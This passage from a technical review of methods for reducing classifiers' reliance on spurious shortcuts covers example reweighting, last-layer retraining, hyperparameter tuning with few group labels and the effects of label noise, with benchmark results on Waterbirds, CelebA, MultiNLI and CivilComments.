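Group labels matter most in the validation set, where they are used to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by at least 10 points for every method. Group DRO dropped to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached when its settings were chosen with validation group labels. Someone who can label only a few examples should start with the validation set.

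| Available labels | Try first | Then try | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups for all training and validation examples | Group subsampling | Group DRO with strong regularisation, especially if subsampling would discard most of a large dataset with a mild shortcut | Idrissi and colleagues: averages of 78.8% and 80.5%, but 68.9% and 78.0% on MultiNLI |
| Groups for a validation set only | Well-tuned ERM and class reweighting | Just Train Twice, or Spread Spurious Attribute if part of the validation set can be used for training | Idrissi and colleagues: 73.5% for ERM, 76.2% for class reweighting, 74.1% for Just Train Twice; Nam and colleagues: close to group DRO with under 1.5% of the labels |
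| Classes only | Class reweighting | GEORGE, using its clusters for validation too | Idrissi and colleagues, without validation groups: 63.1% for class reweighting, 57.9% for ERM, 54.4% for Just Train Twice; Sohoni and colleagues: gains of about 13 points on Waterbirds and CelebA |

The methods in the last row are the least certain to work, because the clusters may not match the groups that matter. Looking through a few examples from each cluster can still reveal an unsuspected shortcut. Labelling that shortcut on a small validation set then makes it possible to use the methods in the second row.

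## What reweighting changes inside the network

Weighting examples changes the training loss, whether the weights come from a weak model or from group labels, but its effect on what a deep network finally learns is less certain. The weights influence which errors a small model makes because it cannot fit every training example. But a large network can fit them all, leaving no training errors for the weights to influence.

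### Why weights can lose their effect

Consider a linear classifier with parameters $\theta$ and labels $y_i$ of −1 or 1. The margin $m_i = y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i$ is positive when the classifier is right about example $i$, and it grows with the classifier's confidence. The weighted logistic loss is $\sum_i w_i \log(1+e^{-m_i})$. When $m_i$ is large, each term is approximately

$$w_i\,e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \log w_i)}$$

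A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by $\log 19 \approx 2.9$. If the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up $\theta$ always reduces the loss further. The margins then grow without limit while the 2.9 stays fixed, so the weight matters a lot at a margin of 3 and hardly at all at 300.

As the margins grow, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all the loss. Gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin solution, the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same solution.

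A toy dataset shows how this can undo the correction for a shortcut. It has 100 examples and three kinds of input:

- The shortcut is −1 or 1 and matches the label in 95 examples.
- The core feature always has the same sign as the label but is weak, with a size of 0.1.
- Each example has a private input that is 1 for that example and 0 for all others, so the classifier can memorise it.

The private inputs are useless on new examples, where only the shortcut and the core feature contribute to the score. The table shows these contributions, scaled so that a new aligned example scores 1. A negative score means the classifier chooses the wrong label.

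| Training | Core feature | Shortcut | New conflicting example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, after one step | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.98 |
| Conflicting examples weighted by 19, after one step | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted or unweighted, in the limit | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.64 |
| Only 5 aligned and 5 conflicting examples, in the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Giving each of the 5 conflicting examples a weight of 19 balances them against the 95 aligned ones, so the first step leaves the shortcut's parameter at zero. In the limit of training, the classifier still uses the shortcut and memorises the 5 examples that the shortcut gets wrong, because it converges to the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared parameters that gives every example a margin of at least 1. That sum is 16.5, while relying on the core feature alone would require a parameter of 10, whose square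 is 100.

The last row differs because deleting aligned examples changes which points the boundary has to separate. Giving them a lower weight does not.

### Evidence from deep networks

The proof of this limit covers linear models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary deep networks behave similarly. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled "dog". After 1,000 epochs, Byrd and Lipton found no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

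The differently weighted networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of them gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The 82% comes from majority votes over nine seeds, which remove some random variation, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it still suggests that the weights had little lasting effect.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same pattern when they trained BERT to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, so they often stop while the weights still matter. In these experiments, Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes and did not deliberately add a shortcut to the data.

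Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the effect on data with shortcuts. They weighted each group in inverse proportion to its size and varied the model's size. On CelebA, they used image networks of different widths. On Waterbirds, they fitted a linear classifier to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of a pretrained network's features.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, best small model | Worst-group accuracy, models that fit all training examples |
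|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | under 40% |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | at most 57.6% |

Average accuracy improved with model size on both datasets, so someone who looked only at the average would choose a model with poor worst-group accuracy. In artificial data, larger models did better on the worst group when the researchers removed the shortcut or made the groups equally large. This suggests that increasing model size hurts worst-group accuracy only when there is a strong shortcut.

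Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples each solution has to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the examples that conflict with it. If the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, a model that uses the core feature has to memorise some examples from every group. They prove that, for linear models, this difference can lower a large model's worst-group accuracy to a third or less, while a small model stays above 75%. The proof assumes that at most 1 example in 2,001 conflicts with the shortcut, far fewer than in Waterbirds, so it shows the mechanism more than it predicts benchmark results.

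Their explanation also accounts for the success of subsampling. A large network trained on a group-balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA reached 84.9% accuracy on the worst group and 88.9% on average. The best small network, trained on all the data with reweighting, reached 74.4% and 88.7%.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the fading effect and extends it to weights that the model learns during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) also covers algorithms that keep changing the weights, such as group DRO, provided that the weights eventually converge.

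### How early stopping and strong penalties help

Early stopping ends training before the margins become large compared with the logarithms of the weights. A strong penalty on parameter size (weight decay, or L2 regularisation) keeps the margins small however long training lasts. In the toy example, a very strong penalty leads to nearly the same solution as the first training step, so the weighted classifier relies on the core feature.

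In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the explanation, since dropout does not penalise large parameters. The weights also kept some effect in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.

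Liu and colleagues chose a very strong penalty for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds, which fits this pattern. Without the penalty, the weight of 100 on each error would have mattered less and less as the network fitted the training set.

Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting with no obvious connection to it. A practitioner might calculate that a weight of 19 balances the two backgrounds in the loss, but the trained network's reliance on the background still depends on the penalty and the stopping time, so the practitioner has to tune all three together.

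### Retraining only the final layer

In a deep classifier, a series of layers turns the input into features, and a final linear layer combines the features into a score for each label. Reweighting could lower reliance on a shortcut by improving the features or by changing how the final layer combines them.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how much the final layer can do by itself. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

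1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set, without weights.
2. Discard its final layer and compute the features of a small held-out set in which all groups are equally large.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to those features, with a penalty that drives many of its parameters to zero.

They took the held-out examples from the validation set, keeping all of the smallest group and sampling the same number from each other group. That gives 133 images per group on Waterbirds. To use more of the data, they repeated the last step on ten random samples and averaged the classifiers. Each cell below shows worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

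| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% | 65.9% / 82.8% | 55.6% / 92.1% |
| Final layer retrained | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

These worst-group accuracies are higher than Liu and colleagues' results for Just Train Twice on all four datasets. They are also close to those for group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where retraining is 3 points lower. The comparison with Just Train Twice is uneven because, although both methods need group labels on the validation set, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained on those examples.

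Average accuracy fell on every dataset, and part of that drop is unavoidable. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in a regression model, relying less on a shortcut can increase error on data like the training data, where the shortcut is useful.

### Core features in ordinary networks

Retraining the final layer can work only if the network has already learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested the networks on birds against a plain grey background.

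| Background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, normal images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never seen a conflicting image could recognise the birds once the background was gone. However, all these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a final layer to the features of a pretrained network without training the network itself on Waterbirds. This reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they also trained the network on Waterbirds. Most of the ability to recognise the birds therefore came from pretraining, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

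Experiments without pretraining are more informative. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half, the core feature, was another handwritten digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the shortcut was right in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new final layer could recover the core feature almost as accurately as a network trained without the shortcut.

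When the shortcut was always right, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new final layer still gave high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. An ordinary network can therefore fail to learn a core feature well if that feature is much harder to learn than a perfectly reliable shortcut.

### Comparing the features of different methods

If group DRO teaches a network better features, it should keep its advantage over ERM when both networks get a new final layer fitted to the same balanced data. Izmailov and colleagues made this comparison. The table gives their worst-group accuracy results, with early stopping for group DRO.

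| Dataset | ERM | ERM, retrained | Group DRO | Group DRO, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments, four groups | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

Retraining the final layer shrinks Group DRO's lead on CelebA from 46.6 points to 1.7. Weighting the training examples by class or group gives similar results. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that these methods help mainly by improving the final layer.

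The same test shows that when training continues for too long, the benefit is lost mainly in the final layer. Without early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 68.5% on Waterbirds and 66.3% on CelebA. Retraining the final layer raised these figures to 88.2% and 90.4%, so the earlier layers had kept nearly all the information about the core feature, and the original final layer was combining it badly.

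Weight decay also acted mainly on the final layer. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after retraining. On a dataset of satellite images, however, some weight decay improved the features.

The choice of pretrained model made more difference than the training method. On MultiNLI, replacing standard BERT with DeBERTa-Large, a larger and more accurate language model, raised worst-group accuracy after retraining from 73.8% to 84.8%. MultiNLI is also a better test of feature learning than Waterbirds, because a new final layer reached only 37.4% when it used BERT's features from before training on the task.

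Izmailov and colleagues did not test Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure or residual fitting. Their results probably apply to Just Train Twice, which also uses fixed weights to balance the data. The results are weaker evidence about residual fitting, where the weak model changes what the main model has to predict.

### Retraining with fewer group labels

Building a group-balanced set requires group labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, first tried balancing the held-out set by class only, which needs no group labels even for choosing settings. They then developed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), whose best version compares two stages of the same network:

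1. Train a network by ERM and save a copy from early in training.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples and collect those on which they disagree.
3. Get class labels for the collected examples.
4. Continue training the final layer on these examples, leaving the other layers fixed.

The early copy resembles the weak model in Just Train Twice, but SELF uses disagreements instead of errors. Disagreements worked better, and finding them requires no class labels on the held-out set. Fewer than 3% of the held-out examples then needed a class label, in some cases as few as 20. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

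| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments, four groups | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Final layer retrained, balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Final layer retrained, balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF came within about 3 points of group-balanced retraining on every dataset. It still used a small validation set with group labels to choose its settings, but LaBonte and colleagues report that 1% of those labels was enough.

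*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) uses weights instead of selecting examples. An ordinary network scores held-out examples from the training distribution, and its final layer then trains again with each example weighted in proportion to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the network's probability for the correct label, $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights favour errors. With $\gamma = 4.4$, an example at $\hat p = 0.02$ gets 68 times the weight of one at 0.98 in the same class. At that setting, the total weights of four very unequal groups became 23%, 15%, 31% and 31%. With $\gamma = 0$, the method only balances the classes.

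In effect, the first network serves as a weak model that scores only examples it did not train on.

### Balance in the held-out set

LaBonte and colleagues called class-balanced retraining a "free lunch" because using part of the training data for ERM and the rest to retrain the final layer sometimes worked better than training on all of it. They could not explain why this helped when both parts had the same shortage of examples that conflict with the shortcut.

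In December 2025, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues offered an explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their results did not support their first hypothesis, that retraining benefits from gradient descent's tendency towards the maximum-margin solution. The new final layer was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin did not predict its test accuracy well. The slow convergence is also a reason not to expect the toy example's limit to describe a normally trained network.

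They then varied the ratio of conflicting to aligned examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for ERM and for retraining. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ERM baseline on the held-out examples. Retraining tended to improve on ERM only when the held-out set had a better balance of groups than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after retraining correlated strongly with that of ERM on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with averages above 0.9. On CelebA, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.93.

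This accounts for much of the "free lunch". On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues took the held-out images from the validation set, where the groups are better balanced than in the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they balanced the classes during ERM by upsampling, which is unstable on these datasets, so their baseline was weak. Hill and colleagues argue that automatic feature reweighting also works by balancing the groups, since it gives more weight to examples that the first network gets wrong.

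Retraining with balanced classes did have one advantage, which is that it usually matched the best class-balanced ERM network, even when it started from a network harmed by a poor balancing method. A practitioner can therefore correct the balance on a small held-out set without training the whole network again. This suggests using a weak model to find conflicting examples in the held-out data and retraining only the final layer on them, which would take much less computation than training a second full network.

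### What would show that the features are better

Higher worst-group accuracy does not show that a method has improved the features, because fitting a new final layer to the same features can produce the same gain. A convincing test would train two copies of the same pretrained network, one by ERM and the other with the weak model, then fit a new final layer to each using the same balanced data. The second copy would have better features if its worst-group accuracy were still higher by more than the variation between runs.

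The task also has to leave room for improvement, and Waterbirds leaves little when the network is pretrained. On a better task, an ERM network with a retrained final layer would perform much worse than a network trained on data without the shortcut.

A network can retain information about the shortcut without using it to choose a label, so we can't judge how much it relies on the shortcut by how easily a classifier can recover the shortcut from its features. On CelebA, gender became harder to recover during ordinary training in many networks, while on MultiNLI the presence of negation became easier to recover, even as the core features improved.

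Kirichenko and colleagues report one case in which retraining only the final layer was not enough. Image networks often classify by texture where people would use shape. When texture and shape pointed to different labels, an ordinary ImageNet network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Most of the difference between the last two figures presumably comes from the features.

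The advantage nearly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary photographs, with 34.7% for the whole network and 30.6% for the final layer alone. Methods that use a weak model usually keep the aligned examples in the training set, so they may be closer to this mixed-data case.

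## Choosing settings and recognising failure

Using a weak model adds settings to those of ordinary training. Just Train Twice requires choosing when to stop training the weak model and how many times to copy each example it gets wrong, as well as the usual learning rate and penalty on parameter size. Lokhande and colleagues point out that practitioners have to recheck such settings on every new dataset, and that mistakes in the first stage carry over into the second. Choosing good settings usually requires group labels, even for methods that train without them.

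### Tuning for the worst group or for the average

Liu and colleagues tuned three such methods twice, once for worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once for average accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
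| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

With average tuning, all three did worse than ERM tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

Tuning for average accuracy favours settings under which the example weights have little effect, because the worst group is too small to change the average much. Suppose a validation set has the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set. Raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% would add only 0.35 percentage points to the average, and losing half a point on landbirds on land would cancel the gain. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to a weaker penalty on parameter size and more epochs.

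### How many group labels tuning needs

Liu and colleagues also shrank the validation set and tuned Just Train Twice again for worst-group accuracy.

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption attributes the drop at one twentieth to CelebA, but the figures and main text show that it happened on Waterbirds.

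A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images. The full set has 133 waterbirds on land, so about 13 remain. If the true accuracy on this group is 86.7%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.867 \times 0.133}{13}} \approx 0.094$$

or about 9 points. A single image changes the score by almost 8 points. At one twentieth, with about seven images, the standard error is 13 points. With all 133, it is 3 points.

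Such a noisy score is enough to rule out a disastrous setting but not to rank good ones. If ten settings all had a true accuracy of 86.7% and made independent errors, there would be an 82% chance that at least one of them got all 13 images right. The practitioner would then choose that setting because it was lucky, and greatly overestimate its accuracy. The 86.9% result with one tenth of the set therefore does not show that 119 images are generally enough. On CelebA, one twentieth of the set contains only about nine blond men, so the steady results there are probably also partly due to luck, or to most of the settings searched being acceptable.

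The number of labelled examples in the smallest group therefore matters more than the size of the validation set. Reducing the standard error to 5 points at this accuracy takes about 46 images. A random sample of 200 from the Waterbirds training distribution would contain two or three waterbirds on land, so someone who can label 200 images should look for about 50 examples of each group. The weak model's errors are a good place to look, but a sample drawn only from them omits the conflicting examples that the weak model gets right.

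It also helps to try few settings and to prefer a value when nearby values work too. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice did well with any stopping time between 40 and 60 epochs, which is better evidence than one high score. The final accuracy should be measured on examples that were not used to choose the settings.

### Tuning without group labels

The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on whichever label the model predicts worst. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found it surprisingly effective in a benchmark of 20 methods on 12 datasets.

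How clearly validation accuracy shows reliance on a shortcut depends on the mix of examples in the validation set. Given the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for standard training (ERM) on Waterbirds, overall accuracy on waterbirds is 84% if half of them appear on land, as in the benchmark's validation set. It rises to 95% if only 5% do, as in the training set, because the network's weakness on waterbirds on land then hardly affects the average.

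*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* uses the weak model's predictions in place of the shortcut's value. This 2023 paper divides the validation set into cells $S_{y,b}$, each containing the examples with label $y$ for which the weak model predicts $b$. With $K$ classes, the score is the average accuracy over the cells:

$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b}\frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|}\sum_{i \in S_{y,b}} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]$$

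Here $\hat y_i$ is the main model's prediction. If the weak model classifies Waterbirds images only by background, the four cells are the four groups. The paper recommends using the worst cell instead of the average when there are few classes. With many classes, most cells are small or empty, since even ten classes give 100 cells.

*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) finds clusters in the training set, assigns the validation examples to them, and tunes for accuracy across the clusters. It reports that this selects robust models. Tuning on inferred groups fails if the groups have little to do with the shortcut.

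Two other results suggest that average accuracy can sometimes be enough to choose a model. Giannone and colleagues chose their final model by average accuracy and lost only about 5% compared with Just Train Twice tuned with group labels. This result comes from Waterbirds alone, and they call it preliminary. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to training examples that resemble a reference set of validation examples. The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.9% with group labels on the validation set and 89.3% without them.

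Jo and colleagues think the second figure benefits from the balanced Waterbirds validation set. Half of its images conflict with the shortcut, so average accuracy already reveals reliance on the background. They also took their learning rate and weight decay from earlier protocols, which may have used group labels to choose them. A new project whose validation set is drawn from skewed training data would have neither advantage. Liu and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind need either group labels or a validation set that represents the expected change in conditions. Someone who cannot label groups should therefore try to collect validation examples from another place, period or source.

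### Signs of failure

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled examples fill the error set | Average accuracy falls sharply, sometimes below chance, and a sample of the errors shows many wrong labels | Correct the labels first, use fewer copies, or select uncertain examples instead of errors |
| The main model loses useful easy examples | Accuracy falls on typical aligned examples | Reduce the weights, or add the main model's ordinary loss |
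| Reliance moves to a second shortcut | Accuracy improves on the groups used for tuning but not on data from a new source | Test each suspected shortcut separately, and add a weak model for the second one |
| Hard but irrelevant examples get extra weight | The error set is much larger than the likely number of conflicting examples | Balance the labels, and change the weak model's stopping time |
| Average accuracy falls | Losses on aligned groups outweigh gains on conflicting ones | Choose the model by the mix of groups expected in use |

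Average accuracy below chance can also mean that the weak model was too strong. Reading a sample of the error set usually distinguishes the two causes.

### How wrong labels take over the error set

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples and two possible labels. The shortcut conflicts with the true label in 1% of the examples, and the recorded label is wrong for 5% of those and 5% of the rest. The weak model always follows the shortcut, and the main model trains on 50 copies of each example the weak model gets wrong.

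| Example | Number | In error set | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, correct label | 9,405 | no | 9,405 |
| Aligned, wrong label | 495 | yes | 24,750 |
| Conflicting, correct label | 95 | yes | 4,750 |
| Conflicting, wrong label | 5 | no | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 | 38,910 |

Only 16% of the error set consists of useful conflicting examples, and the other 84% is mislabelled. The five mislabelled conflicting examples are not in the error set because the shortcut matches their wrong labels.

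After copying, a classifier that uses only the core feature matches 36% of the recorded labels, while one that always predicts the opposite of the shortcut matches 76%. The main model can therefore lower its training loss by reversing the shortcut, but it would then misclassify nearly every ordinary example.

With a noise rate of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ copies, wrong labels outnumber correct ones among aligned examples once

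$$\lambda\eta > 1-\eta$$

At 5% noise, that happens with more than 19 copies. It happens at about 1% noise with the 100 copies that Liu and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, and at about 14% with the six they chose for text. Without noise, balancing the two values of the shortcut would take 99 copies here, so noise rules out the weight the method would otherwise need.

Wrong labels in the validation set also weaken tuning by inferred groups. If that set had the same mix, a perfect classifier would average about 58% across cells, and one that used only the shortcut would average about 50%. If all the labels were correct, the averages would be 100% and 50%.

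Oh et al. (2022) measured the damage in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* by flipping randomly chosen training labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, on Waterbirds. The last row shows their own method.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.7% / 96.9% | 64.8% / 94.5% | 64.9% / 91.3% | 62.9% / 89.3% |
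| Learning from Failure | 71.0% / 94.7% | 71.0% / 91.4% | 72.6% / 85.8% | 66.0% / 89.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% / 86.5% | 56.5% / 67.0% | 6.0% / 13.5% | 2.7% / 10.7% |
| Entropy-based debiasing | 82.8% / 93.4% | 84.2% / 91.4% | 83.2% / 88.7% | 81.8% / 85.4% |

With two labels, an average accuracy of 10.7% means the main model has learned to give the wrong answer, as in the worked example. At 10% noise, the damage is milder than the formula suggests, perhaps because a real weak model fits some of the wrong labels, which keeps them out of the error set.

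Learning from Failure still worked with noise on Waterbirds but failed on CelebA, where 10% noise cut its worst-group accuracy from 78.8% to 8.0%. Just Train Twice still reached 74.8% on CelebA with 10% noise, but averaged only 24.5% with 20% noise. Its standard deviation across runs was then 36 points, so one good run doesn't show that the method is reliable at that noise level.

### Selecting uncertain examples

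Training the weak model with a noise-resistant loss does not keep mislabelled examples out of the error set. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that such a model correctly does not fit the wrong labels, so its predictions differ from the recorded labels and those examples still count as errors.

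Oh and colleagues instead select examples on which the weak model is uncertain, measured by the entropy of its prediction. A landbird in a forest mislabelled "waterbird" has a high loss, but the prediction has low entropy because the weak model confidently predicts "landbird". For a simplified linear model, they prove that wrong labels are no more common among the most uncertain examples than in the whole training set. Wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples.

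Oh and colleagues' method needs the weak model to be unsure on conflicting examples, whereas error-based methods work best when it is confidently wrong on them. They therefore penalise overconfidence and average the predictions of several versions of the weak model saved during training. They also train it with mean absolute error, so that it is less likely to memorise wrong labels. With 30% label noise on Waterbirds, conflicting images made up as much as 30% of the selected set, compared with 5% of the training set.

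Laboratory measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins contain natural noise. On one dataset of such measurements, training again with extra copies of the highest-loss examples raised the worst group's mean squared error from 0.86 to 1.20. Selecting examples by uncertainty lowered it to 0.79.

### Correcting labels from their neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues clean the labels before looking for errors. They compute each example's features with a trained network, find its $k$ nearest neighbours, and replace its label with the majority label among them. If all the neighbours truly belong to the same class and each has a 20% chance of being mislabelled, a vote among 11 is wrong 1.2% of the time. At 30% noise, this rises to 7.8%, so noisier data need more neighbours. But using too many can also cause errors if they include examples from another class.

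They combined this correction with two methods that retrain only the final layer. One, RAD, uses a heavily penalised linear classifier as its weak model and upweights that model's errors. At 20% noise on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 50.7% without the correction and 89.9% with it. The other is a version of SELF that trains on the errors with the highest loss, which are the most likely to be mislabelled. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% without noise to 7.6% at 10% noise, and the correction raised it to 89.6%.

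These experiments assume that the network producing the features was trained on clean labels. Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that features tolerate label noise fairly well, but later experiments by Jo and colleagues show that the assumption matters.

### Reweighting by optimal transport

Jo and colleagues do without a weak model. Their method has five steps:

1. Compute features for the training and validation examples with a pretrained network that has not trained on the task.
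2. Build a reference set from validation examples with group labels. This normally contains only conflicting examples, but for evenly spread label noise it contains equal numbers of aligned and conflicting ones in each class.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training set's weight onto the reference examples. The cost of each move is the squared distance between the two examples' features. This is the optimal transport problem.
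4. For each training example $i$, compute $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that example had slightly more weight.
5. Train the model once, with weights proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$. The number $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. The classes get equal total weight, and a cap limits the largest weights.

A typical aligned image has a different background from the reference images, and a mislabelled one usually has a different kind of bird, so both get little weight. On Waterbirds without added noise, the average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land, compared with 1 in ordinary training.

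Distance to the reference set is not enough by itself to set the weights. When Jo and colleagues based the weights on distances to the nearest reference examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.7%, compared with 90.9% using optimal transport. Many similar training images can all be close to the same few references, but optimal transport makes them share those references' limited weight.

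The table compares worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at different noise rates. The second row comes from Stromberg and colleagues and the others from Jo and colleagues.

| Method | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| RAD with corrected labels, features from clean data | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| RAD with corrected labels, noise throughout training | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
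| Optimal transport | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Group labels alone do not protect against label noise, as the first row shows. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses, and wrong labels also produce high losses.

Jo and colleagues then put wrong labels only in the conflicting groups. When 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong, about 144 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (3%) were mislabelled. Worst-group accuracy fell to 7.5% for RAD with corrected labels and to 78.3% for optimal transport. Even a low overall noise rate can therefore be a severe problem, so anyone checking labels should check the conflicting examples separately.

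The method's advantage depends on clean validation data. On Waterbirds, its standard reference set has 599 conflicting images, more than twice as many as the training set has. A reference set of about 60 still gave 89.8% accuracy, but the other settings stayed the same, so this does not show that 60 group labels would also be enough for tuning. When 30% of the reference labels were wrong, accuracy was 82.5%. On CivilComments at 30% noise, optimal transport scored 63.1%, about the same as automatic feature reweighting (63.3%), probably because the main problem there is the shortage of toxic comments.

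Entropy-based selection is competitive when noise is heavy. With 30% noise on CelebA, Oh and colleagues reported 77.8% for it and 78.2% for optimal transport. Without added noise, optimal transport was ahead by 8 points. Optimal transport looks like the better choice for someone with a trusted validation set and group labels, though the evidence so far comes from one paper.

### A second shortcut

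Removing one shortcut can leave another as the easiest way to predict the label. Suppose the background matches the bird in 95% of images and brightness matches it in 90%, independently of the background. Giving the images with conflicting backgrounds a weight of 19 stops the background from predicting the label, but brightness still matches the label in 90% of the weighted data.

A main model that relied entirely on brightness would then score about 90% in each of the four groups defined by bird and background. Its worst-group accuracy would look high even though it had learned nothing about birds. Only a test on images where brightness conflicts with the label would reveal the shortcut.

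Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a related pattern in their language experiments, where correcting for word overlap hardly helped BERT on pairs that test reliance on the hypothesis alone. Jo and colleagues note that researchers have only recently begun to study multiple shortcuts, so there is little evidence on how often reliance moves from one to another in practice. A practitioner should at least label a second plausible shortcut in the test set and also measure accuracy on examples where that shortcut suggests the wrong label.

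### Hard examples and useful easy ones

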